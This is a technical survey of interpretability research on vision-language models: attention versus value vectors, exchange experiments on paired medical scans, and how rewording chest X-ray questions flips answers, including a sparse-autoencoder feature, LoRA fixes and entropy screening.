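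Rewording a question without changing its format probably has less effect than changing the format. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the internal vectors of all the text tokens with vectors carrying different image information, then checked whether the answer followed the text or the image tokens. For questions about where one object is relative to another, the answer followed the text tokens in 87% to 98% of cases under all four wordings shown. For object recognition, switching between open-ended and multiple-choice questions changed which tokens the answer mainly followed. When the text tokens carry most of the image information, it is worth comparing the maps from the question's words as well as those from the answer position.

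#### Less attention on the finding

In the PSF-Med study, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured the share of the model's attention that fell inside the radiologist's box on 200 chest X-ray cases from PadChest. The share averaged 8.4% for questions whose answer changed under at least one rewording and 14.2% for questions whose answer held. They suggest that the model changed its answer because it wasn't attending properly to the evidence.

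This comparison uses different questions, usually about different X-rays, so it doesn't measure whether attention moved when the wording changed. The result would be the same even if attention had been at 8.4% under both wordings of every unstable question.

Box size could also produce the difference. A small finding has a small box, which tends to get less attention. It is also harder to see, so the model may be less sure of its answer. Dividing each box's share of attention by its share of the image area would help separate these explanations, as would control boxes like those in the chest X-ray audit.

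That audit gives another reason for doubt. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the fully fine-tuned version of MedGemma changed its answers least often when questions were reworded, yet its attention was no better aligned with the patches that affected the answer. Stable answers evidently don't require faithful attention. A direct test of the PSF-Med explanation would measure attention in the same box under two wordings of the same question, both when the answer changes and when it doesn't.

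### When the answer holds but the model's state changes

Pairs with the same answer may not be processed the same way inside the model, which affects their use as a baseline. Wani and colleagues compared final-layer vectors from Qwen3-VL-2B before and after small changes to an image, measuring each difference as a percentage of the typical distance between two unrelated images. For vectors averaged over the words of a freely generated answer, a sideways shift moved them 4% of that distance, a rotation moved them 9%, and overlaid text that told the model what to answer moved them 78%.

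The paper presents the last figure as evidence that a model can keep its answer while its internal state changes almost as much as if it had seen another picture. Two things weaken that reading. The average appears to include images whose answer did change, which happened in 19% of the runs with this kind of text. The model may also have worded its answer differently, which would change the vectors even if it chose the same option.

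The vectors at the last position of the prompt avoid the second problem, and the paper relies on them more. For multiple-choice questions, their average cosine similarity to the original was 0.995 after a shift and 0.918 after overlaid text. The changes rank in the same order, but the effect looks much smaller.

Overlaid text is also a change to the image that a model should register. If a model processes "Answer is B" but doesn't follow it, its state should change while its answer stays the same, which is good behaviour. Random strings and empty boxes of the same size changed only 6.4% and 4.3% of the answers, which suggests that most of the disruption came from the meaning of the text rather than the area it covered.

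These measurements are of internal vectors, so they don't show how much attention maps change when the answer stays the same, but they give a reason to measure it. If maps often change while the answer doesn't, low similarity between the maps in a pair with different answers isn't enough to show that attention caused the difference. The margin can also shrink a lot without changing sign, so a pair counted as stable may have come close to a different answer. Sorting pairs by how far the margin moved, as well as by whether the answer changed, would separate these pairs from those whose margin barely moved.

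## Same attention, different image content

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each image patch, but not the value vectors, which carry the information the head takes from those patches. If the value vectors change, the answer can change while the map stays the same.

In this example, a model with a single attention layer answers a yes/no question about an image with two patches. As before, a patch's push is the margin the model would reach if that patch had all the attention weight.

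| | Patch A | Patch B | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, both images | 0.8 | 0.2 | | |
| Pushes, first image | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = +0.7 | yes |
| Pushes, second image | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | no |

For both images, the heatmap is brightest on patch A, and the model did read most from that patch. But the patch contained evidence for "yes" in the first image and for "no" in the second.

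A patch's content can change without changing its weight, because a head uses different matrices to compute the patch's key and value vector from the same running vector. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the running vector has 4,096 numbers and a head's key only 128, so many changes to the running vector leave the key unchanged. If such a change alters the value vector, the head gives the patch the same weight but takes different information from it.

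Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found that the image keys in LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell into two groups, one of which was nearly constant across 1,000 photos. These constant keys dominated the early layers and appeared again in the late ones. A head with such keys will produce much the same map for any photo, as long as its query stays similar. The best of the model's value vectors, by contrast, held enough detail to outline objects and to match points on an object between two photos.

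This explanation applies only if the value vectors differ between the two runs. When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, they differ only if the images do. Text placed before the image can also change the value vectors. When Liu, Kamath and colleagues preceded a photo with a sentence saying it showed a highway at night, the score for outlining objects from the value vectors rose from 63.4 to 68.2. A sentence describing the wrong setting lowered it to 62.1.

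### Adding the value vectors to the map

One remedy is to include the value vectors in the map. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured a position's contribution by the length of its weighted vector:

contribution = a_i ‖f(x_i)‖

where f(x_i) is the value vector after the head's output matrix. They applied this to BERT, an early transformer for text. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give large weights to the separator marks between passages, although changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. The lengths explain why. The more weight a separator got, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the product stayed small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

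They also used the measure to match words in a German-to-English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate against a reference set of word pairs was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. This tests plausibility, since it compares the matches with pairings that people consider correct.

However, a length is never negative, so this measure has the same polarity problem as the weights. If patch A's value vector reversed direction but kept its length, its push could go from +1.0 to −1.0 without changing the length-based map.

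Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include direction:

c_i = a_i × (‖v_i‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, v_i)

Here o is the output of the head, or of the whole attention layer, and v_i is again the value vector after the output matrix. The contributions add up to 1, and a position that opposes the output has a negative contribution. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its weight to a patch whose vector has length 1, and 0.2 to a patch whose vector has length 2 and points the opposite way. The second patch is dimmer on the attention map but cancels half of what the first adds, so the output has length 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the contributions are +2 and −1.

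In the text model Llama-3.1-8B, the weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. Excluding the first token, an attention sink, raised this to 44.9%, and weights and direction together then explained 83.4%. These figures show how far the weights are from the contributions, but not that the contributions are faithful. The paper tested faithfulness by removing value vectors in four text models. Removing those with the highest contributions harmed predictions more than removing those with the highest attention weights, and removing those with the lowest contributions harmed them less.

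The measure still describes only a position's effect on the output of attention, not on the answer. A patch can dominate that output and have no effect on the margin if later layers are insensitive to the direction of its contribution. Gradient-weighted attention comes closer to measuring the effect on the margin because it also depends on the answer's score.

### Scans with and without a contrast agent

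Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether attention weights or value vectors account for a changed answer. They used their paired CT scans of the liver and MRI scans of the brain and breast, taken with and without a contrast agent. The dataset has 84,998 questions about 3,295 patients, nearly all of whom have scans both with and without the agent.

The questions are whether a lesion is present, whether there is one or several (for the brain, whether there is tumour, swelling or both), and which of three marked regions contains a lesion. The correct answers come from existing outlines of the lesions. The two scans in each pair are aligned, so a given patch covers the same tissue in both.

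The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B and MedGemma-4B on both plain and contrast scans. Each model states the evidence and then gives its answer. For one patient, a model called the liver tumour "Solitary" on the plain scan and "Multiple" on the contrast scan, even though the two attention maps look very similar.

They then selected the questions that a model had answered wrongly from the plain scan but correctly from the contrast scan. For these questions, the average cosine similarity between the two attention maps was 0.715 for Qwen3-VL and 0.711 for MedGemma on brain scans, and 0.694 and 0.735 on breast scans. The image's total share of attention also changed from layer to layer in nearly the same way for both scans.

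### Exchanging weights and value vectors

Similar maps suggest that the value vectors made the difference, but they don't establish it. The exchange experiment goes further:

1. Run the model on both scans and keep the weights on the image tokens and the value vectors of those tokens.
2. Run the plain scan again with the weights from the contrast scan and its own value vectors.
3. Run the plain scan again with its own weights and the value vectors from the contrast scan.
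4. Do the same in the other direction, putting the plain scan's weights or value vectors into the contrast run.

An invented example shows why both directions are useful. Suppose the two images from the start of this section also differ in their weights, with 0.8 and 0.2 for the first and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. The four combinations give these margins:

| | Value vectors of first image | Value vectors of second image |
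|---|---|---|
| Weights of first image | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Weights of second image | +0.4 | −0.5 |

Moving the second image's weights into the first run lowers the margin by 0.3. Moving the first image's weights into the second run has no effect, because both patches have the same push in that run. Someone who tried only the second exchange would conclude that the weights were irrelevant.

The table below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the team made the exchange at all layers.

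| Scans and model | Weights into plain run | Values into plain run | Weights into contrast run | Values into contrast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, Qwen3-VL | +22.4 | +37.6 | −8.0 | −24.9 |
| Liver, MedGemma | +34.8 | +57.8 | −12.3 | −32.1 |
| Brain, Qwen3-VL | +15.8 | +26.6 | −6.9 | −10.8 |
| Brain, MedGemma | +22.3 | +46.2 | −11.5 | −22.5 |
| Breast, Qwen3-VL | +14.7 | +41.7 | −13.2 | −25.0 |
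| Breast, MedGemma | +21.2 | +54.6 | −9.2 | −32.5 |

All the selected answers from plain scans were wrong before the exchange, so a gain of 37.6 points means that the exchange corrected 37.6% of them. Of the 237 selected answers from Qwen3-VL on the liver, moving the weights corrected 53 and moving the value vectors corrected 89.

Moving the value vectors had a larger effect than moving the attention weights in all twelve comparisons. When the team changed one layer at a time, changing the middle layers had the largest effects, and the peak effect was again higher for value vectors. The result also held for two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B that the team had trained separately, one on plain scans and one on contrast scans. Moving the attention weights between these copies corrected 21.2% of the answers on liver scans, while moving the value vectors corrected 33.0%.

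But moving the attention weights also corrected between 15% and 35% of the wrong answers, which would be impossible if the two runs had the same attention. A cosine similarity of 0.7 leaves room for differences that affect the answer, and averaging over heads may have hidden others. The experiment therefore shows that *most* of the transferable difference between these scans was in the value vectors, but it isn't a clean example of identical attention with different answers.

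The result also doesn't show that models are generally more sensitive to value vectors than to attention weights, although the paper's wording suggests they are. A contrast agent changes how tissue looks but not where it is, so we would expect it to change the content of the patches more than which patches the model attends to. If two images differed in where the tumour was, changing the attention weights might have the larger effect.

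For Qwen3-VL on the liver, moving the value vectors corrected 37.6% of the answers but raised the average probability of the correct answer by only 5.5 points. If the corrected answers accounted for the whole rise, each would have gained about 15 points on average. Many of them may therefore have been close calls that a modest change could reverse. The two figures may also come from different procedures, such as scoring a fixed response and generating a new one. Reporting the margins would help to settle this.

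The paper reports only separate exchanges of the weights and the value vectors. It would also be useful to exchange both together. If that corrected nearly all the answers, the ones that neither exchange could correct alone would depend on the combination. If it corrected only 60%, much of the difference would have to reach the answer some other way, such as through the words of evidence that the model had already written.

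### Whether any disturbance would do

A more serious problem is that the team selected only questions the model answered wrong from the plain scans and right from the contrast scans. Any disturbance that changes whether some answers are correct can therefore only raise accuracy on the plain scans and lower it on the contrast scans. Replacing the value vectors might have had the larger effect just because it disturbs the model more.

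Random guessing can't explain all of the gains. The liver questions have two, three or four options, so a model that guessed would be right at most half the time, and MedGemma reached 57.8%. However, a disturbance could correct answers without making the model guess at random, since anything that changes a wrong "no" to "yes" on a yes/no question corrects it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the reverse selection, questions that Qwen3-VL had answered correctly from the plain scan and wrongly from the contrast scan:

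| Scans | Weights into plain run | Values into plain run | Weights into contrast run | Values into contrast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | −26.5 | −42.7 | +19.1 | +36.8 |
| Brain | −14.0 | −19.3 | +20.1 | +25.4 |
| Breast | −13.3 | −29.6 | +23.7 | +40.0 |

Here the value vectors from the contrast scan made the answers worse, so they don't always help. Their effect followed the answer the model had given on the scan they came from, as one would expect if they carried the reason for that answer. But the reverse selection has a corresponding weakness, because its answers all start out right and a disturbance would also lower their accuracy.

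The noise test helps somewhat here, though the paper uses it for a different purpose. The team put the contrast scan's value vectors into the plain run, then added random noise to the attention weights while keeping the total weight on the image the same. On the original selection of liver questions, Qwen3-VL's gain fell from 37.6 points to 34.6 with 25% noise and 32.1 with 50%. MedGemma's fell from 57.8 to 54.6 and 49.2. Even with 50% noise, the gains were larger than those from moving the attention weights alone. The paper presents this as evidence that the value vectors help even when the model attends to somewhat different places.

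This is reasonable but incomplete, because noise might correct some wrong answers by itself. The paper doesn't report the natural control, which is to add the same noise to the plain run without moving any value vectors.

With the reverse selection, the loss on the liver shrank as the noise grew, from 42.7 points to 35.3 and then 23.5. On the breast, it shrank from 29.6 to 25.9 and then 23.7. If moving the value vectors only disturbed the model, disturbing it further with noise should not have restored correct answers. A better explanation is that the value vectors carried misleading content and the noise made the model use less of it. The evidence is limited because the liver results cover only about 68 questions, and on the brain the loss grew slightly, from 19.3 to 21.1.

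Two more controls would be fairly easy to run. The first would exchange value vectors in pairs where both answers were right. If only the content matters, nearly all the answers should stay the same. The second would use value vectors from another patient's scan, which would disturb the model at least as much but carry the wrong evidence.

#### An exchange with stronger controls

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran an exchange with controls of this kind. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes and supplied a correct first reply, which named the quarter of the picture containing a particular object. The model then had to count the objects of a given colour in that quarter.

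For each scene, the team made two altered copies, recolouring some of the objects so that the correct count differed from the original and between the copies. While the model was computing its answer, they replaced the key and value vectors of all the image tokens with those from one of the copies. With either copy, the model gave that copy's count more often. A general disturbance would be unlikely to favour that particular count.

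The procedure itself did not impair the model. When the team replaced a scene's key and value vectors with copies of themselves, the model produced exactly the same text in every case they checked. Recolouring an object outside the relevant quarter caused no clear loss of accuracy.

The results support the claim that the content stored at the image tokens can determine the answer. They don't separate the effect of that content from the effect of the attention weights, because the team also exchanged the keys, which help set the weights. Exchanging only the value vectors, with these same controls, would combine the strengths of the two studies.

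Once the model had written down the colours it needed, the exchange no longer produced an observable shift towards the altered count, apparently because the model could then rely on its own text. The models in the contrast study also wrote down their evidence before answering, so the value vectors may have affected the answer mainly by changing that evidence. An attention map taken only at the answer word could miss where this happened.

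### A baseline from unrelated scans

The similarity of about 0.7 still has no baseline. Even without the black background, any two brain scans have much the same shape and position, and the questions come in only a few forms, so the maps for two different patients might also be quite similar.

Evidence from other models suggests this is possible. *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* (2025) reports that attention in a given layer is spread over the image tokens in a highly similar way even for examples from a different task. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) used relevancy propagation to make a map for a model given an entirely black image. Fewer than 10% of the image tokens held more than half of the relevancy, and the pattern was much the same for other meaningless images and questions. Nearly constant keys, like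 those in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, could produce such similarities.

One would get the baseline by comparing a patient's plain scan with another patient's contrast scan, using the same question, layers and rule for excluding background. If the similarity between these unrelated scans were 0.68, a value of 0.71 would be almost no help in judging whether the model had attended to the same evidence. If it were 0.3, a value of 0.71 would be good evidence that most of the attention pattern had stayed in place.

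The exchange results measure what happens to the answer when the weights or the value vectors change, however similar the maps are, so they don't depend on this baseline.

### Content that doesn't reach the answer

The value vectors can change without changing the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of the normal images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 images it got right, it gave the same answer after the edit.

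The correct count was often present inside the model even when the model answered with the familiar one. The team trained small classifiers to predict the count from the running vector at the last position of the prompt. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar answer to an edited image, a reliable classifier at some intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%.

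They then copied the running vector from the edited image's run into the normal image's run, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this hardly moved the margin between the two counts. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift rose from 0.067 to 0.223. Almost all of that increase came from the attention step, and the MLP block contributed nothing measurable. At the last layer, the shift was 0.301. Replacing the vector there gives the edited image's own output, so even the full effect of the edit on the margin was small.

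Liu, Kamath and colleagues found a similar gap between the value vectors and the model's answers. One task was to choose which of two pictures had the same art style as a third. Choosing the picture with the most similar value vectors gave the right answer on about 81% of the questions, while the model was right on 53.8%, close to chance. On 33.3% of the questions, comparing value vectors gave the right answer and the model gave the wrong one. The comparison somewhat favors the value vectors, because the researchers supplied the rule for comparing them, while the model had to work out its own.

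Even when two images produce the same attention map and the same answer, the model may still have extracted different content from them. If the maps match but the answers differ, a difference in the value vectors is only a possible cause until we swap the vectors between the images and find that the margin between the answers changes.

### Whether the answer should have changed

A model's answer can reasonably change when the images contain different evidence. If a second liver tumour shows up only with contrast, a model may reasonably answer "solitary" from the plain scan and then correctly answer "multiple" from the contrast scan. The first answer counts as an error in the dataset because the patient has several tumours, but a radiologist who saw only the plain scan might have given it too. Radiologists' answers from the plain scans alone would show which of the models' errors were avoidable.

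Similar maps don't indicate a fault here either, because a model should be able to attend to the same part of the liver in both scans and detect more in one of them. The map is a poor explanation of the difference because it leaves out what the model detected.

If the second image is instead the same film exported a little brighter or shifted by two pixels, the answer should stay the same, but the value vectors can still change. Swapping the value vectors or the attention weights between the two runs, after lining up the patches if the image has shifted, would show whether a changed answer came from the content of the image tokens or from the attention weights.

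## Same image, different wording: finding the cause and checking the repair

When two wordings of a question get different answers about the same X-ray, the content of the image tokens usually can't be the cause, because the image comes before the question. The words can still change the answer directly, and a map of the image doesn't show that effect.

### What the image map leaves out

The position that produces the answer attends to the question's words as well as the image, and the MLP blocks then process the combined content. An attention map over the image shows neither the words' contribution nor the MLP blocks'.

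Suppose, for simplicity, that the image and the wording each add a fixed amount to the margin. The image adds +0.7 under both wordings, while the first wording adds −0.5 and the second −0.9.

| | Image | Wording | Margin | Probability of "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | +0.7 | −0.5 | +0.2 | 0.55 | yes |
| Second wording | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.45 | no |

The model can use the same content from the same patches in both runs, so the two maps can be identical. The answer changes even though the probability of "yes" falls by only 0.10. This probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), counting only "yes" and "no".

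Running each wording again without the image helps to check this explanation. In the example, the margins would be −0.5 and −0.9, so the gap between the wordings would still be 0.4. If the gap disappeared without the image, the wording must have changed what the model took from the image, and it would make sense to look for a change in attention. The check is approximate because MLP blocks don't simply add contributions together. Given what Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues found, it works better to remove the image by blocking attention to its tokens than by replacing it with a grey picture.

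### How often rewording changes the answer

Sadanandan and Behzadan built the PSF-Med benchmark to measure this on chest X-rays. The April 2026 version has 26,850 questions about 9,785 images from the US, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 rewordings. One language model wrote the rewordings, and another, GPT-5-mini, kept only those that would have the same yes/no answer as the original question for every possible chest X-ray. A third model agreed with GPT-5-mini's verdict on 458 of 500 pairs.

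Across nine models, the flip rate, meaning the share of rewordings that changed the answer, ranged from 3.3% for the fully fine-tuned MedGemma-4B on the US collection MIMIC-CXR to 36.8% for RadFM, an older radiology model. The share of questions with at least one flip is higher and grows with the number of rewordings. For the original MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR, it was 12.4% for questions with three rewordings and 18.2% for questions with five. Two flip rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same unit and a similar number of rewordings.

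Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed 6–8% of answers. Restructuring the sentence changed 10–15%. Switching between ways of asking whether something is present, such as "Is there X?" and "Can X be identified?", changed 25–35%. Some of these last changes may reflect real differences in meaning, because GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation patterns.

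Newer models also flip. SAIL Lab, the University of New Haven group that maintains the benchmark, tested several commercial and open models in August 2026 on the 500 hardest questions from each collection. The flip rate per rewording ranged from 5.7% for Kimi K3 to 11.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5's rate was 8.4% without extended reasoning and 9.5% with it, so reasoning gave no visible benefit.

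In the April study, flips in one model barely predicted flips in another, with an average correlation of 0.07 between models. The flips therefore can't mainly come from a shared set of ambiguous X-rays or badly worded questions.

The benchmark also provides evidence for the text route. Rewording changed MedGemma-4B's answer on 44.3% of questions about whether a finding was present when the image was blank, and on 18.2% with the real X-rays. Wording alone can change this model's answers, and the real image seems to prevent many of these changes. That fits the arithmetic above, since a large contribution from the image makes the wording less likely to change the sign of the margin.

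### Tracing flips to one feature

To find out what changes inside the model, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 cases in which rewording a question flipped MedGemma-4B's answer. In each case, a text-similarity model rated the two questions as nearly identical in meaning, and both answers were unambiguous. The answer changed from "yes" to "no" in 94 cases and from "no" to "yes" in 64.

They compared the running vectors at the last position of the prompt, at layer 17 of 34. Such a vector has 2,560 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the vector x as a sum of directions w_i from a long, fixed list:

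x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i w_i

Here b is a constant vector. The amounts f_i are never negative, and training pushes most of them to zero, so the sum uses only a few directions at a time. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope that it corresponds to one recognisable property of the input. This autoencoder has 16,384 features, and about 77 are active at a typical position. Google DeepMind trained it on Gemma, the general-purpose model from which MedGemma was built, but it also reproduces MedGemma's vectors almost perfectly.

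In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most between the two wordings. In one case, "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) gave a margin of +8.75, and "Is pleural fluid present?" gave −0.625. The feature was at 0 for the first question and 268 for the second.

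To test whether the feature contributed to the change, they removed the difference from the second run and let the model continue:

x_edited = x_second − (f_second − f_first) w

where f is the amount of feature 3818 and w its direction. The margin rose from −0.625 to +2.0, and the answer returned to "yes". The edit closed 28% of the gap between the two margins. The same edit with ten randomly chosen features closed 8% on average.

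Across all 158 flips in the PSF-Med study, the edit closed 44.8% of the gap on average and reversed 23 flips, or 15%. On 158 pairs whose answers had agreed, it moved the margin by only 0.03 on average, so it doesn't simply disturb the model. It had little effect when the feature had hardly changed. These results are good evidence that the feature contributes to many flips in this model, but more than half of the average gap has other causes.

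What the feature represents is less clear. In the PSF-Med study, Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret it as a response to formal language, which makes the model more reluctant to answer "yes". They report values of 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and 0 to 50 for "Does this show X?" In the fine-tuning study, however, they report 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and 0 for the formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?", and conclude that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about ruling something out. Neither interpretation explains the pleural effusion case, where both questions are fairly formal and ask about presence. The feature's effect on the margin is the same whatever it represents, but predicting which new wordings will cause flips requires knowing what it represents.

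The experiment also doesn't rule out a role for attention to the image. Heads after layer 17 compute their queries from the vector that the edit changes, so the edit may change how they attend to the image. Repeating the experiment with those heads' attention weights on the image tokens held fixed would test this. If the margin recovered just as much, the feature would have to act through the words and the MLP blocks.

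#### Two repairs without training

A simple repair is to set feature 3818 to zero for every question. On MIMIC-CXR, this lowered the share of questions with a flip from 15.6% to 10.8%, but it also lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing a control feature of similar size left the flip rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%. On the Spanish collection, PadChest, zeroing feature 3818 lowered the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%.

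Another repair needs no access to the model's internals. A set of rules rewrites every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before the model receives it, which lowered the flip rate to 12.4%. With sampling off, two questions rewritten as the same sentence should get the same answer, so nearly all the remaining flips must come from wordings that the rules failed to convert or converted differently. The rules cover 14 findings and their common synonyms, and a longer list would probably help. This repair makes the answers more consistent but doesn't make the model any better at handling wording, so their accuracy depends on how well the model answers the one wording chosen.

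### Training the model to answer consistently

In the fine-tuning study of March 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained LoRA matrices for MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of equivalent questions. For each pair, training minimised

L = ½ [D_KL(p ‖ p′) + D_KL(p′ ‖ p)] − log p(y) − log p′(y)

where p and p′ are the model's yes/no probabilities under the two wordings and y is the correct answer. The bracketed term penalises disagreement between the wordings, and the other terms penalise wrong answers.

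The first attempt used only the disagreement term. The model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

With the full formula, the flip rate on 158 test questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and the average difference between the two margins fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change well within chance. On 250 questions from PadChest, a dataset not used in training, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Training on the correct answers could produce some of this stability by itself, and training a model without the disagreement term would show how much.

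The study's title refers to the choice of layers. Because feature 3818 sits at layer 17, the team trained layers 15 to 19. They then tried other layers on a separate set of questions:

| Layers trained | Average margin difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% |

Training the early layers worked best, although the feature that motivated the training is in the middle of the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that training early layers stops the effect of the wording before it develops, while training later layers has to correct it. This is plausible, but the early range also covers eleven layers and the middle range only five. The number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because the late range has nine and did worst. Training any of the three ranges eliminated flips on these questions, so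 the comparison depends only on the margins.

The result shows that the place where a difference is easiest to detect, whether a feature or a head's attention, is not necessarily the best place to repair a flip.

### Near-ties and large swings

In the flip from +0.2 to −0.2, the two answers are nearly tied, so almost any change to the input could reverse the result. If all flips were like that, we could handle them by reporting the margin and distrusting answers with small margins.

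Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested how far this works. They measured the model's uncertainty from a single run as

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "yes". H is largest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and it approaches 0 as the model becomes certain. For a yes/no answer, ranking by H is the same as ranking by how close the margin is to zero.

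They used a version of MedGemma-4B with fine-tuned middle layers. Of 861 PadChest questions, 114 had at least one rewording that changed the answer. Entropy predicted which questions these were with an AUC of 0.823; the AUC was 0.821 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.83 for a fine-tuned LLaVA-Rad on PadChest. When MedGemma answered only the 80% of PadChest questions it was most certain about, errors fell from 8.6% of answers to 3.3%, and flips fell from 12.1% to 5.7%.

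Entropy is therefore a useful warning that takes little compute, but it misses many flips. Those percentages correspond to about 104 flips before the screening and 39 after it, so the model still answered more than a third of the unstable questions.

The pleural effusion question would have passed any such screen, because its margin of +8.75 means a probability of "yes" above 99.9%. The rewording lowered that probability to about 35%. Other flips also went well past zero. In 62 of the 158 traced flips, removing the feature's change closed more than half of the gap, yet only 23 answers in the whole set changed back. Therefore, in at least 39 cases, the reworded question had a margin further from zero than the original.

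Work on general images supports the same conclusion. In the butterfly example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, the probability of "yes" varied widely. Across their questions, the model's confidence predicted stability under rewording (correlation 0.28) much less well than it predicted stability under small image changes. If confidence is roughly bell-shaped among both stable and unstable questions, a correlation of 0.28 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67, well below 0.82.

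Part of the difference may come from the fine-tuning. If rewording moves a model's margin by only about 0.3, almost every flip must start from a margin near zero, and most flips will be detectable from entropy. In a model whose margin moves by 1.6 on average, flips can start much further from zero. The original LLaVA-Rad had an even higher AUC than the fine-tuned one, at 0.95, but it answered "yes" to 89.6% of the questions and rarely flipped, so it is a poor test case. For a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, it is safer to ask the question in several ways and record the margin each time.

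### Whether a steadier model still uses the image

A model that ignores the image can be perfectly consistent, like the one that learned to say "yes" to everything. In a similar case on SAIL Lab's leaderboard, LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on only 0.8% of PadChest rewordings, but it had said "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions. SAIL Lab leaves such results out of its averages.

Every repair therefore needs a check that the answers still depend on the image. The PSF-Med study checked this with text-only agreement, measured with a blank image, and swap sensitivity, the share of answers that change when the model receives another patient's X-ray. The results below are for 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present.

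| | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a flip | 18.2% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Text-only agreement | 66.4% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Swap sensitivity | 30.8% | 19.6% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B changed its answers about half as often as the 4B model when the question was reworded, but it kept far more of its answers when the image was removed. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that some of its consistency comes from stable guesses based on the text.

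They may be right, but the figures need a baseline. A perfect model asked about findings present in 15% of X-rays would have a text-only agreement of 85% if it answered "no" whenever it got a blank image. Its swap sensitivity would be 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%. MedGemma-27B's 19.6% is lower, which is a modest sign that it uses the image less than it should. On a smaller set with verified answers, it was slightly more accurate than the 4B model (74.8% against 71.2%). These measures would be easier to interpret if they were reported with the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes".

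The difference in flip rates is also less settled than the table suggests. When the same study counted individual rewordings on MIMIC-CXR, the order reversed, and the 27B model had the higher rate, at 10.6% against 6.7% for the 4B model. On the August leaderboard, the 27B model again had the lower rate on MIMIC-CXR, at 6.4% against 8.3%.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* provides a clearer case. It tested SlideChat, an assistant that answers multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. SlideChat answered 74.82% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it, and giving it the wrong slide made no detectable difference. Without the slide, the language model it was built from got only 43.52%, close to the 40.7% from always choosing the most frequent letter. The gap of about 31 points evidently came from regularities SlideChat had learned from its training questions.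 Of the four systems tested, SlideChat also changed its answers least when the questions were reworded.

The same study replaced the correct option with "none of the above". A model that checks the slide should reject the remaining options, but SlideChat scored lower than it would have by always choosing the most frequent letter. This test can check any repair on multiple-choice questions without editing the image.

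#### Sorting answers into four groups

Averages can't show whether the stable answers are the ones that ignore the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, therefore sort individual questions by whether the answer survives every rewording and whether it changes when they remove the image:

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
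|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answers for some wordings | Fragile | Worst |

They applied this to original and fine-tuned versions of MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad. The MIMIC-CXR set had 98 questions for MedGemma and 78 for LLaVA-Rad, with about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The PadChest sets had 861 and 732 questions, respectively, and 81% of the correct answers were "yes".

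| Model | Questions | Ideal | Fragile | Dangerous | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | MIMIC-CXR | 31.6% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 29.6% |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 trained | MIMIC-CXR | 21.4% | 13.3% | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers trained | MIMIC-CXR | 17.3% | 2.0% | 78.6% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | MIMIC-CXR | 3.9% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 14.1% |
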